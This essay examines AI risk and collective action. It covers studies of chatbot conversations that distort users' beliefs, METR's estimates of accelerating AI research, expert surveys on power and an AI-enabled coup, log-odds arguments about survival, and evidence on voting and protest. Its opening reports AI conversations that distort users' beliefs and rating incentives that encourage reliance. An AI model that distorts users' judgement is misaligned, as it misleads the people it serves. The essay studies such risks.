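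Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The proportion of worrying conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the study could not determine.

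Users rated these conversations more highly than average. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's judgement or sent messages it had written, and some users wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings may therefore encourage people to rely on the models' judgement instead of their own, even if nobody at the company wants that.

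The study is limited because transcripts seldom show what users did afterward, and taking advice isn't always a loss of agency. Someone who follows a correct warning to see a doctor may gain years to make their own choices. The study also doesn't measure influence over public affairs, which a person who thinks entirely for herself may still lack.

The best recent evidence on how AI will affect the distribution of power is about what experts expect. In July 2026, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* described a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Almost 70% thought frontier AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI, while 54% expected dozens of states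 and other groups to be able to. The danger of an AI-enabled coup is greater if only a few can. One of the experts' main worries was regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are meant to supervise them.

These are opinions about 2035 from people who mostly don't build AI. The outcome of a demand by a large group of workers whom AI could replace would be more informative. If they win a lasting guarantee, such as a share in the profits that a later government can't easily cancel, fears about lost leverage should diminish. If their strike doesn't stop any work and politicians who promised to help them find that they can't, that would be significant evidence for the theory of gradual disempowerment.

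### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades in which to correct errors, Karnofsky hopes for at least some months, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance. Who is right depends largely on how fast AI is improving compared with the people and institutions that supervise it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence about the speed of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, and they took no payment. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

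Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

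*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of progress implies a far larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, researchers must work nine times as fast to improve methods three times as fast.

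New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5 in her simple model, a fivefold speed-up would be enough to triple the pace of ideas. Either way, simple extrapolation suggests that continued acceleration at this rate would lead to superintelligence within about a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although the analysis behind this is among the material Anthropic redacted.

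METR also measures the time horizon of public models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research group, also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

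The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A steady line on METR's chart therefore doesn't mean that difficulty is rising steadily.

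At the present pace, a horizon that is too high by a factor of 2.3 makes the forecast wrong by only about four months. Even the factor of 33 that Naam found between extrapolations and OpenAI's internal work would change it by only about a year and a half, if the factor stayed constant. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October, which is the best reason to expect more time than METR's chart suggests. The models' weaker judgement may partly explain the gap. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, a task that is hard to train for because no program can check the answers.

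Institutions are not speeding up to match AI progress. Only 5% of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. They thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. If AI advances at twice its old pace, a rule that takes two years to agree and enforce would arrive after what used to be four years of progress.

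Over 70% of the experts considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The intrusions of 2026 were a small test of this idea. Industry leaders called for a slower pace afterward, but the Trump administration refused (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A worse accident might have more effect, but waiting for one is a poor plan if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first really serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

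Anthropic's own warning system worked slightly better in 2026. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The review appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

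Outside reviewers can thus catch a problem, and a company can respond within days. But if METR was right about July, almost four months passed before anyone outside the company learned of it, and in that time Anthropic may have made progress that would have taken nearly eight months at the old rate. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to see the data.

If the next such assessment finds progress running at three or four times the old rate while outsiders still learn of each threshold months late, that would be evidence against the view that there is plenty of time. A finding that progress had slowed to near its old rate, because experiments or judgement had become the bottleneck, would support that view. So would a case in which a company or regulator responded to a warning sign by holding back a powerful system before it did any damage, and released it only after independent reviewers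 agreed that the fault was gone.

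## How much one person can change the odds in principle

A regulator is more likely to hold back a faulty system if enough voters have demanded it, and reviewers are more likely to find the fault if somebody has designed a good test. One more person doing either improves the odds a little. How much depends on how likely success already is, whether the contribution only counts if enough other people join in, and what would have happened without it.

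### A small push at different odds

Adding 0.01 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) multiplies the odds by about 1.01. This raises a 50% chance of success by 0.25 percentage points, but raises a 2% or 98% chance by only about 0.02 points.

A small change d in the log-odds of an outcome changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d, because the derivative of the log-odds with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)). The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, which is why Karnofsky and others have said that effort counts most when the odds are middling.

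This assumes that the same work changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting odds. Suppose two people are trying to open a combination lock. One thinks it has three dials, and the other thinks it has ten. If they learn the first digit, the first person's estimate of the chance of opening it with one guess rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The second person's rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion. They disagree about how likely the guess is to work, but they agree that learning the digit made success ten times as likely.

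Paul Christiano gave a similar example about alignment. He put the risk of doom at about 20% and supposed that Yudkowsky put it at 99%. A great research success might lower Christiano's figure to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. Measured in percentage points, the benefit is ten times larger on Christiano's view. But the success multiplies the odds of survival by 2.25 on his view and by about 2 on Yudkowsky's, so by that measure they nearly agree about how much the research achieved.

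In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) doubts that this scale is the natural one for valuing such work. Statisticians mostly use it because it simplifies their equations. He also shows that the value of reducing a risk can depend on whether the danger recurs. If humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction every year, permanently halving the risk adds two years of survival on average. If the yearly risk is 1%, halving it adds a hundred years. So work on a small recurring risk can be worth more than work on a large one, even though p(1 − p) is smaller for the small risk. Superintelligence is closer to a single event if, as many people on both sides expect, the first few years determine most of what follows.

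A good future also depends on several conditions, and a push on one raises the overall chance more if the others are likely to be met. In the earlier illustration, three conditions with chances of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6 gave a good future a 27% chance. A push of 0.01 on the first condition, avoiding an AI takeover, adds about 0.07 percentage points to the 27%. The same push on either of the others adds about 0.11 percentage points, because those conditions have more room for improvement.

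People tend to give too little to the risks humanity is least likely to survive. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked several hundred Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks, all of which humanity had to survive. The participants spread the money too evenly. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, even though it looks far less impressive. The first change makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, and the second makes it 3.2%.

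### Log-odds as a measure of worthwhile effort

On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky proposed, mostly seriously, that people measure their efforts in log-odds of survival. He thought humanity's chances were so poor that doubling them would take them "from 0% to 0%", which would not motivate people. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", which meant making a serious attempt and continuing to face the facts. He defined a unit of dignity as one doubling of the odds of survival.

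When the odds of survival are very poor, a large group can achieve much more per person than one person acting alone. Suppose survival has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and ten projects each double the odds. The first project adds only a tenth of a percentage point, while the tenth raises the chance from about 34% to about 51%, a gain of nearly 17 points. The tenth project would also have added only a tenth of a point if it had come first. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity could add up to survival, though he warned readers not to expect it.

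Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from escaping into comfortable assumptions. Someone may reason that everyone will die if a scheme can't work, so they may as well assume it will work. A person who does this three times, each time assuming something with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. He added that such desperate schemes usually do harm, and he told readers not to lie or abandon their ethics for them.

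One objection in the replies was that maximising average log-odds can lower the chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival. Another is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance, so its overall chance is 0.55%. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second plan. But its average log-odds are equivalent to a chance of only about 0.3%, so someone who maximised dignity would choose the first. They might also refuse to find out how hard alignment is, because the answer could lower their average log-odds.

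Yudkowsky answered that log-odds are a guide for the short term, while in the long term people should maximise the probability itself. He compared this to a gambler who expects many more bets and stakes only part of her money each time, even when a bigger stake would win more on average, because she needs money left for later bets. This reasoning works if humanity will have many more chances to improve its position. But for the last decision before superintelligence, the plan with the 0.55% chance is better.

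*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's goal but objects that his phrase is depressing, since it suggests a patient who has stopped fighting an illness. It recommends thinking like a card player who is losing badly, works out which unlikely cards could still win the game (her "outs"), and plays so that she will win if one of them comes. Several readers replied that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways that humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly believes that only one way is left may take terrible risks for it and ruin others they never noticed. For most people, choosing between these slogans matters less than continuing to look for good plans and avoiding reckless ones.

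### Thresholds and deciding votes

Many political efforts have no visible effect until they reach a certain size. Suppose a campaign for an AI treaty succeeds if it attracts enough supporters, that the number needed is equally likely to be anything up to a million, and that success would add five percentage points to the chance of a good future. As long as the campaign has fewer than a million supporters, the next one has a one-in-a-million chance of taking it over the threshold. Multiplying this by 0.05 shows that one more supporter raises the chance of a good future by an average of one in 20 million.

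That is the same as dividing the five points equally among a million people, although nearly all of them will have made no difference. If the five points all came from a lower risk of extinction, each supporter would save an average of 400 of the eight billion people alive today. The figure is so large because at most a million people have to act, while everyone on Earth benefits.

One person's chance of changing the outcome is similar to a voter's chance of deciding an American presidential election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that, if it was, the state's vote would be tied. They estimated that the average American had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the election,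 and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a one-in-10-million chance.

Some other estimates have been far too low. One implied a chance of one in 10 followed by more than 2,600 zeros, because it treated every voter as a coin with the same known bias, such as 50.5%. With over a hundred million such coins, the share of heads is almost certain to be very close to 50.5%, so a tie is practically impossible. Real forecasters don't know the bias that precisely. Ord (2023) points out in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that events this model ruled out for the lifetime of the universe have already happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, depended on a single vote in one district.

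Ord derives a minimum chance of casting the deciding vote from the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. He assumes that the probabilities of the possible results have a single peak. The peak is either at a tie or on one candidate's side of it. On a side without the peak, results never become less likely as they get closer to a tie, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side. That side covers half of the possible results, and their total probability is at least the underdog's chance of winning. With n voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is therefore at least twice the underdog's chance divided by n. This is one in n if the contest is even, and one in 5n if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning.

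One person is less likely to change a result that is hardly in doubt. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, notes that California has roughly 20 million voters, but the chance of a tie in its presidential vote is far lower than 1 in 20 million. *Does My Vote Matter?*, an essay in defence of voting, argues that smaller thresholds still matter in such cases. It gives the example of a minor party, which may have a better chance at the next election if it passes one of them. A petition that fails to win a treaty could similarly persuade a senator to hold a hearing.

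Ord's argument is weakest in assuming that the probabilities of different vote shares form a single hill. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, Liron and Enoch (2023) imagine a candidate who is expected to get 52% of the vote. About 4% of voters will do whatever a guru tells them, and he may change his mind. The candidate will then probably get about 52% or about 48%, and a tie is less likely than either. A polling mistake or a terrorist attack just before the election could have the same effect. Liron and Enoch don't know how often this happens, but they find enough examples in research on elections to doubt that it is rare.

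Support for an AI policy may well cluster around one of two levels, depending on whether there is a serious accident. Suppose a treaty needs a million supporters, and the campaign for it will attract about 300,000 without an accident and about three million with one. One more supporter is unlikely to be decisive in either case. That person might do more good by helping to draft the treaty, so that governments have a sound text ready if an accident creates demand for it.

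### Free riding and thresholds out of reach

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share. Everyone benefits if the group succeeds, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Someone who values their own life at $10 million gains only 50 cents from a five-in-100-million cut in the risk of extinction, which is less than the bus fare to a protest. Olson added that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily. A handful of AI companies may therefore lobby more effectively than hundreds of millions of people who would each gain a little from slower development.

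Olson's argument assumes that people count only their own gain. On the figures above, the same bus journey saves 400 lives on average, so anyone who cares even slightly about strangers has a good reason to make it. Gelman likewise thinks people can be rational without being selfish, and that it makes sense for someone who cares about others to vote when an election is close and the stakes are high.

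A harder problem arises if people know that a threshold is out of reach. The usual defence of individual action uses the example of a supermarket that orders chickens in batches of a thousand. A customer who forgoes one chicken has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancelling a whole batch, so on average she prevents the order of one chicken. But Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that in many real cases a person's chance of making a difference is much smaller than this average suggests. Shops and their suppliers throw away unsold meat and tolerate small changes in sales, so one missing customer may change only how much meat is thrown away.

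Suppose a treaty needs between half a million and a million supporters, with every number in that range equally likely. The campaign has 10,000, and everyone involved thinks it has a 1% chance of ending up in that range. The next supporter's chance of being decisive is then 1% of one in 500,000, or one in 50 million. She adds one in a billion to the chance of a good future, a fiftieth of the earlier figure. That would still save eight lives on average, under the same assumption about extinction. If the campaign had no chance of growing that large, she would add nothing by helping it reach the threshold.

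*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) replies to Budolfson that thresholds are hard to predict while a movement is changing people's behaviour. A shop can learn how much its sales vary in a normal year, but past sales are a weaker guide to a year in which many customers are becoming vegetarian. Suppliers also base the size of their buffers partly on past sales, so lower sales today can mean smaller orders later. The same uncertainty probably applies to AI politics, where public opinion has moved quickly and nobody has negotiated a treaty like the one MIRI wants.

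Budolfson's objection may also prove less than it seems to. If a buffer is too large to overcome even if everyone who might realistically join did so, the whole group would be wasting its time, and each member is right not to join. If the group could overcome the buffer, and nobody knows exactly where it ends, each member has some chance of being the one who takes the group past it. The difficult cases are those where the group could succeed but each member has good evidence that others have already done enough or will never do enough.

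Some collective problems may not involve a threshold. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden argues that in some of them the outcomes are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A slightly quieter city may be on a par with a slightly richer one, and still be on a par with it after losing one more car. Multiplying probabilities by values gives no clear answer in such cases. Extinction is not one of them, since hardly anyone thinks it is on a par with survival. Disempowerment might be, for people who can't decide how much comfort would make up for losing a say in public affairs.

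### Rivals and replacements

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody replaces a person who acts, but in a race somebody often does. If an engineer resigns from an AI company on principle, the company hires someone else. Her resignation slows the work only while the post is empty and insofar as her replacement can't do what she could. The same is true of companies. If the leading developer pauses for six months while a rival two months behind continues at the same speed, the most advanced AI arrives two months later, not six. Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

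Two months could still be valuable if safety researchers used them well. People and companies can also promise to stop if their rivals do, and they give up little if the rivals refuse. MIRI asks politicians to make this kind of promise by agreeing to join a treaty if enough other powers do. A voter's support for the treaty is harder to offset than an engineer's decision not to work on AI, because no one takes the opposite side just because she voted. Opponents may still campaign harder if they see the movement growing.

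Replacement also reduces the credit people can take for good work. If a safety organisation has one post and two strong applicants, the successful one adds only the difference between her work and what the other would have done in the post. She adds more if the other applicant would otherwise have left the field, or if money is plentiful and suitable people are scarce. Efforts can also make things worse, as some well-meant ones in AI appear to have done. If an action has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its average benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were sure to help.

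### Similar people's choices

A reader of Gelman's post disputed the starting point of the whole calculation. He argued that if voting were irrational, all the rational people would stay at home and the result would be worse for them, so voting must be rational. He compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If they reason in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice, so they should prefer silence.

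Applied to AI, the argument is that a person deciding whether to join a campaign isn't deciding entirely alone, because thousands of others with similar jobs and worries have read similar articles and are weighing the same considerations. If the reasons persuade her, they have probably persuaded many of the others. Suppose a thousand people will choose as she does. If she joins, she should expect the group to add five in 100,000 to the chance of a good future. Even a selfish person would then have reason to take the bus, because the expected gain to her own life rises from 50 cents to $500 while her costs stay the same.

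Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to act. Causal decision theorists say that a choice should depend only on what it causes, and her decision doesn't cause a stranger in another city to decide the same way. Evidential decision theorists say that she should also consider what her choice tells her about the world, including what others are likely to do. Gelman resisted his reader's conclusion on more practical grounds. Very few people have anything close to a thousand exact copies, and people who differ in how much they have at stake and how much their votes count can reasonably make different choices.

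The argument also changes less than it appears to for someone who already counts everyone's interests. If a thousand people join, the benefit is a thousand times as large, but so is the total time and bus fare they spend. The argument can help with buffers, where small contributions have no effect. If a politician ignores any petition with fewer than a thousand signatures, one signature may be certain to have no effect, but a thousand similar people who decide together can get her attention.

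Choices also move together simply because people copy one another, which doesn't depend on any theory of decision. If each new supporter persuades half a person on average, and those recruits persuade others at the same rate, each original supporter eventually brings in one more person (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), doubling the effect she would have alone. If each supporter persuades 0.9 people, her effect is ten times what it would be alone. But part of this gain disappears if her recruits would soon have joined anyway.

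### A future that may already be settled

Liron and Enoch's election with two likely results has a parallel in the future of AI. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes two hypothetical campaigns for a city council bill. In the first, the members are undecided and will listen to arguments. In the second, the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what the mayor decided. She gives the bill a 50% chance in both cases, but her work is much more likely to matter in the first.

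A 50% chance of a good future could mean that the outcome is really undecided. It could also mean that we don't know whether MIRI is right that alignment is out of reach in the time available, or the optimists are right that ordinary engineering will solve it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. In either case, raising the log-odds of success by 0.01 adds about 0.01 percentage points to the chance. If the chance were really 50%, the same push would add 0.25 percentage points, 25 times as much.

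Forethought turns this into a general rule, in which p now means the chance that success would have if we knew everything that could be known in advance. Because we are unsure of p, it has a range of possible values, with an average and a variance (a measure of how spread out they are). The expected effect of a small push is the size of the push × [average × (1 − average) − variance]. In the example with two worlds, the average is 0.5 and the variance is about 0.24, so the expected effect is about 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01 times the size of the push. For a given average, more uncertainty about p always lowers the expected effect.

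The essay applies the rule to flourishing, which it defines as reaching a mostly-great future if humanity survives. In its thought experiment, many copies of today's civilisation are run with tiny differences, and the quantity to estimate is the fraction of survivors that flourish. Forethought thinks we should be wildly unsure of this fraction. Treating every percentage as equally likely would be too confident, since that makes a figure between 45 and 55% a thousand times as likely as one below 0.01%. Forethought's best guess is that the fraction is probably close to zero, with roughly a 10% chance that it is between 10 and 95%. This uncertainty makes the expected effect of work on flourishing about 60% smaller than it would be if we were certain of the same average.

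Forethought expects a smaller reduction for work on survival, because we know more about it. Nuclear near-misses suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and it is easy to describe ways humanity could survive, such as by advancing technology only cautiously from here. Together, the two reductions about double the estimated value of work on survival relative to work on flourishing. The essay calls a factor of two "small change" when everything else is so uncertain. Forethought also assumes that the same effort moves the log-odds equally in every possible world. That could easily be wrong, since a method that helps a lot when alignment is moderately hard may do nothing when it is extremely hard.

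People's combined effort can matter even when the outcome looks settled, because the default chance in Forethought's model already includes all the work that people are expected to do. A good future might be nearly certain only because thousands of researchers and officials will keep working on it. In that case, one more person would add little, but the chance of a good future would fall if everyone stopped.

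The rule also gives pessimists a reason to consider worlds less grim than the one they expect. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that the chance of success is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. About three quarters of the expected effect of a small push then comes from the less likely world. Yudkowsky's measure gives her no such reason, because a push adds the same log-odds in both worlds. His warning still applies if she relies entirely on one favourite scheme, but she can sensibly prefer work that would help in many moderately hard worlds to work that could help only in a nearly hopeless one.

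### What one more safety researcher might add

A rough calculation of the value of a career in AI safety uses a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Its main version assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of that size would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no field. It also assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from 350 to 700 helps as much as going from 700 to 1,400. On these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms, or about 0.005 percentage points of risk. If the chance of survival were 50%, about 50 such careers would together raise it to about 50.25%, which is a 1% increase in the odds.

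The result depends heavily on the size of the current workforce and on how much an ideal workforce would reduce the risk, but much less on the size of that ideal workforce. If 3,500 people already work in the field, one more averts about 5 microdooms instead of 49. The figure is also about 5 if the ideal workforce would reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points, and about half a microdoom if both changes are right. But raising the ideal size a hundredfold, to ten million, only lowers 49 to about 35. The assumption of logarithmic returns also implies that the first 350 people had already cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 could achieve. Anyone who thinks safety research has achieved much less than that has reason to reject the figure of 49.

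Other versions of the calculation give different answers. If every newcomer adds the same benefit, and expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. If instead the existing 350 have together reduced the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them produced 90% of the benefit, the average researcher averts 286 microdooms. The median researcher averts only 31, which is the better estimate for a student who expects to be typical. Even someone who does better than 90% of the field falls short of the average, because a few people achieve so much.

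Averting a single microdoom would save about 8,000 of the people alive today on average. This makes safety research look far better than almost any other way to save lives, which is a good reason to check the figure. Karnofsky argued in 2011, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, that people should adjust estimates built on guesses towards what they would have expected beforehand. Suppose a reader expected a career like this to avert about 1 microdoom, give or take a factor of 10, and thinks the estimate of 49 microdooms could be wrong by a factor of 100. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her adjusted estimate should be about 2 microdooms, which would still save about 16,000 lives on average.

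The calculation also leaves out whether someone else would have done the same research a little later, and whether it will be finished in time. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 may contribute nothing if superintelligence arrives in 2029, while an experienced engineer who changes jobs now could be useful within months.

On the treaty campaign's figures, each supporter averts a twentieth of a microdoom, so it would take nearly a thousand of them to match one career that averts 49. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, while a thousand supporters giving three hours each would contribute only 3,000, so the campaign would do more than 25 times as much good per hour. This assumes that three hours from each of at most a million people could win a treaty that lowers the risk by five percentage points, and real campaigns have often needed far more from their supporters.

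## What past campaigns show about collective action

The treaty campaign in those calculations was hypothetical. Evidence from real campaigns is hard to interpret because people protest most when opinion is already moving their way. If a government changes a law after a huge march, the march may have persuaded it, or the shift in opinion may have caused both the march and the change in the law.

### Rain as a natural experiment

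Rain helps solve this problem because it makes some protests smaller for reasons unrelated to politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used it in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) to study the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the movement held more than 500 rallies, attended by between 440,000 and 810,000 people. The researchers compared counties where it rained that day with dry counties that had been equally likely to get rain. This came close to choosing at random which places got a large rally.

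In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republicans won about 7% more votes in the dry counties. The Democratic vote hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out new voters more than they converted opponents. Each extra protester produced about 12 extra Republican votes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21. The researchers' rough national total of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes works out at only about seven per protester, so the number of votes each protester produced is uncertain even within the study. Politicians already in office responded too, with representatives from dry districts casting about one more conservative vote in 2010 out of the 24 that a conservative lobby group scored. Madestam and colleagues think this happened largely because strangers met at the rallies and formed local groups that kept working until the election.

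*Do protests work?*, a review of five natural experiments, points out that neighbouring counties tend to get the same weather, so the study's 2,758 counties don't amount to 2,758 independent comparisons. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced as large an effect. Mellon raises a different problem in *Rain, rain, go away*. Researchers have used weather to study the effects of many other things, which implies that rain could influence votes by routes other than protest. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but any other effect of one wet day in April would have had to last 18 months to explain the election results.

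*Do protests work?* gives a 90% chance that protests work in some contexts. Its author discloses a donation to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI, but still rejects one favourable study. That study found that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests had changed votes, but rain also appeared to change votes in six of nine comparison periods. The author has more confidence in a study of the first Earth Day, in April 1970, when Americans demonstrated against pollution. Places where it rained that day had less support for environmental spending years later and more birth defects in the 1980s. Rain on other days predicted neither outcome. It is less clear how the demonstrations could have prevented birth defects, since only one of the five pollutants measured was significantly lower in places that had stayed dry.

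The political scientist Omar Wasow found that the effect of Black-led protests in the 1960s depended on whether the protesters used violence. In overwhelmingly white counties near a peaceful protest, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points compared with similar counties elsewhere. Near violent protests, it fell by 2 to 5 points. In his simulations of the 1968 election without the 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon about three times out of four. The evidence on violent protests is better because Wasow could use rainfall as a natural experiment. For peaceful protests he could only compare similar counties, and *Do protests work?* rates that evidence as low quality.

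### Letters, calls and public opinion

Researchers can measure the effect of phone calls to legislators by assigning them at random, which they can't do with protests. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Rick Cole randomly divided the state's legislators into groups that would receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or none (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm rang voters, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Those who got 65 calls were no more likely to support it than those who got 22.

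An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a 20-point effect from about three messages per legislator. Such a large effect is plausible because each member there represents only about 3,000 people. Members of the US Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* combines the two experiments with data on how often votes are close. It estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, although the figure for Congress could be anything from 810,000 to 17 million. If each message takes ten minutes, 2.2 million of them take about 370,000 hours, or fewer than five 80,000-hour careers, which would be a small effort for an important law.

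Each experiment concerned a single bill in a state legislature. Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a well-publicized issue that divides the parties. Messages are also weaker evidence of voters' commitment now that sending them takes almost no effort. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, which draws on a survey of state legislators, finds that sending more messages makes no difference on prominent issues and does harm on obscure ones. Chatbots that can write a convincing letter in seconds will probably make legislators even more suspicious.

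Some political scientists doubt that ordinary people's views have much effect on policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion polls with what the government then did on 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that the average citizen's preferences had a "near-zero" effect after accounting for the preferences of rich people and interest groups, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time.

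In "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these issues. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. So when the rich get the policy they want, the average citizen usually does too, which makes it hard to tell from such data whose opinion made the difference. Gilens and Page also measured what people told pollsters, which is a poor guide to what happens when people organise. Still, their result suggests that AI won't slow down just because 64% of Americans think it is moving too fast.

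### Nonviolent campaigns and the 3.5% rule

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) reported that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the data to 2019. Among campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded, meaning that they had overthrown a government or won independence within a year of their peak. Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because they attract more people from more parts of society, which makes soldiers, officials and business owners more likely to stop supporting the regime.

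In April 2026, Crabtree and Holbein challenged the original finding in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They say that the book misreported some results, and that the advantage of nonviolence disappears under modest changes to the statistical models. They argue that the data provide no clear basis for saying nonviolence works much better, but they don't claim that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables the same month. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* also lists a paper the two wrote in August, which defends the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

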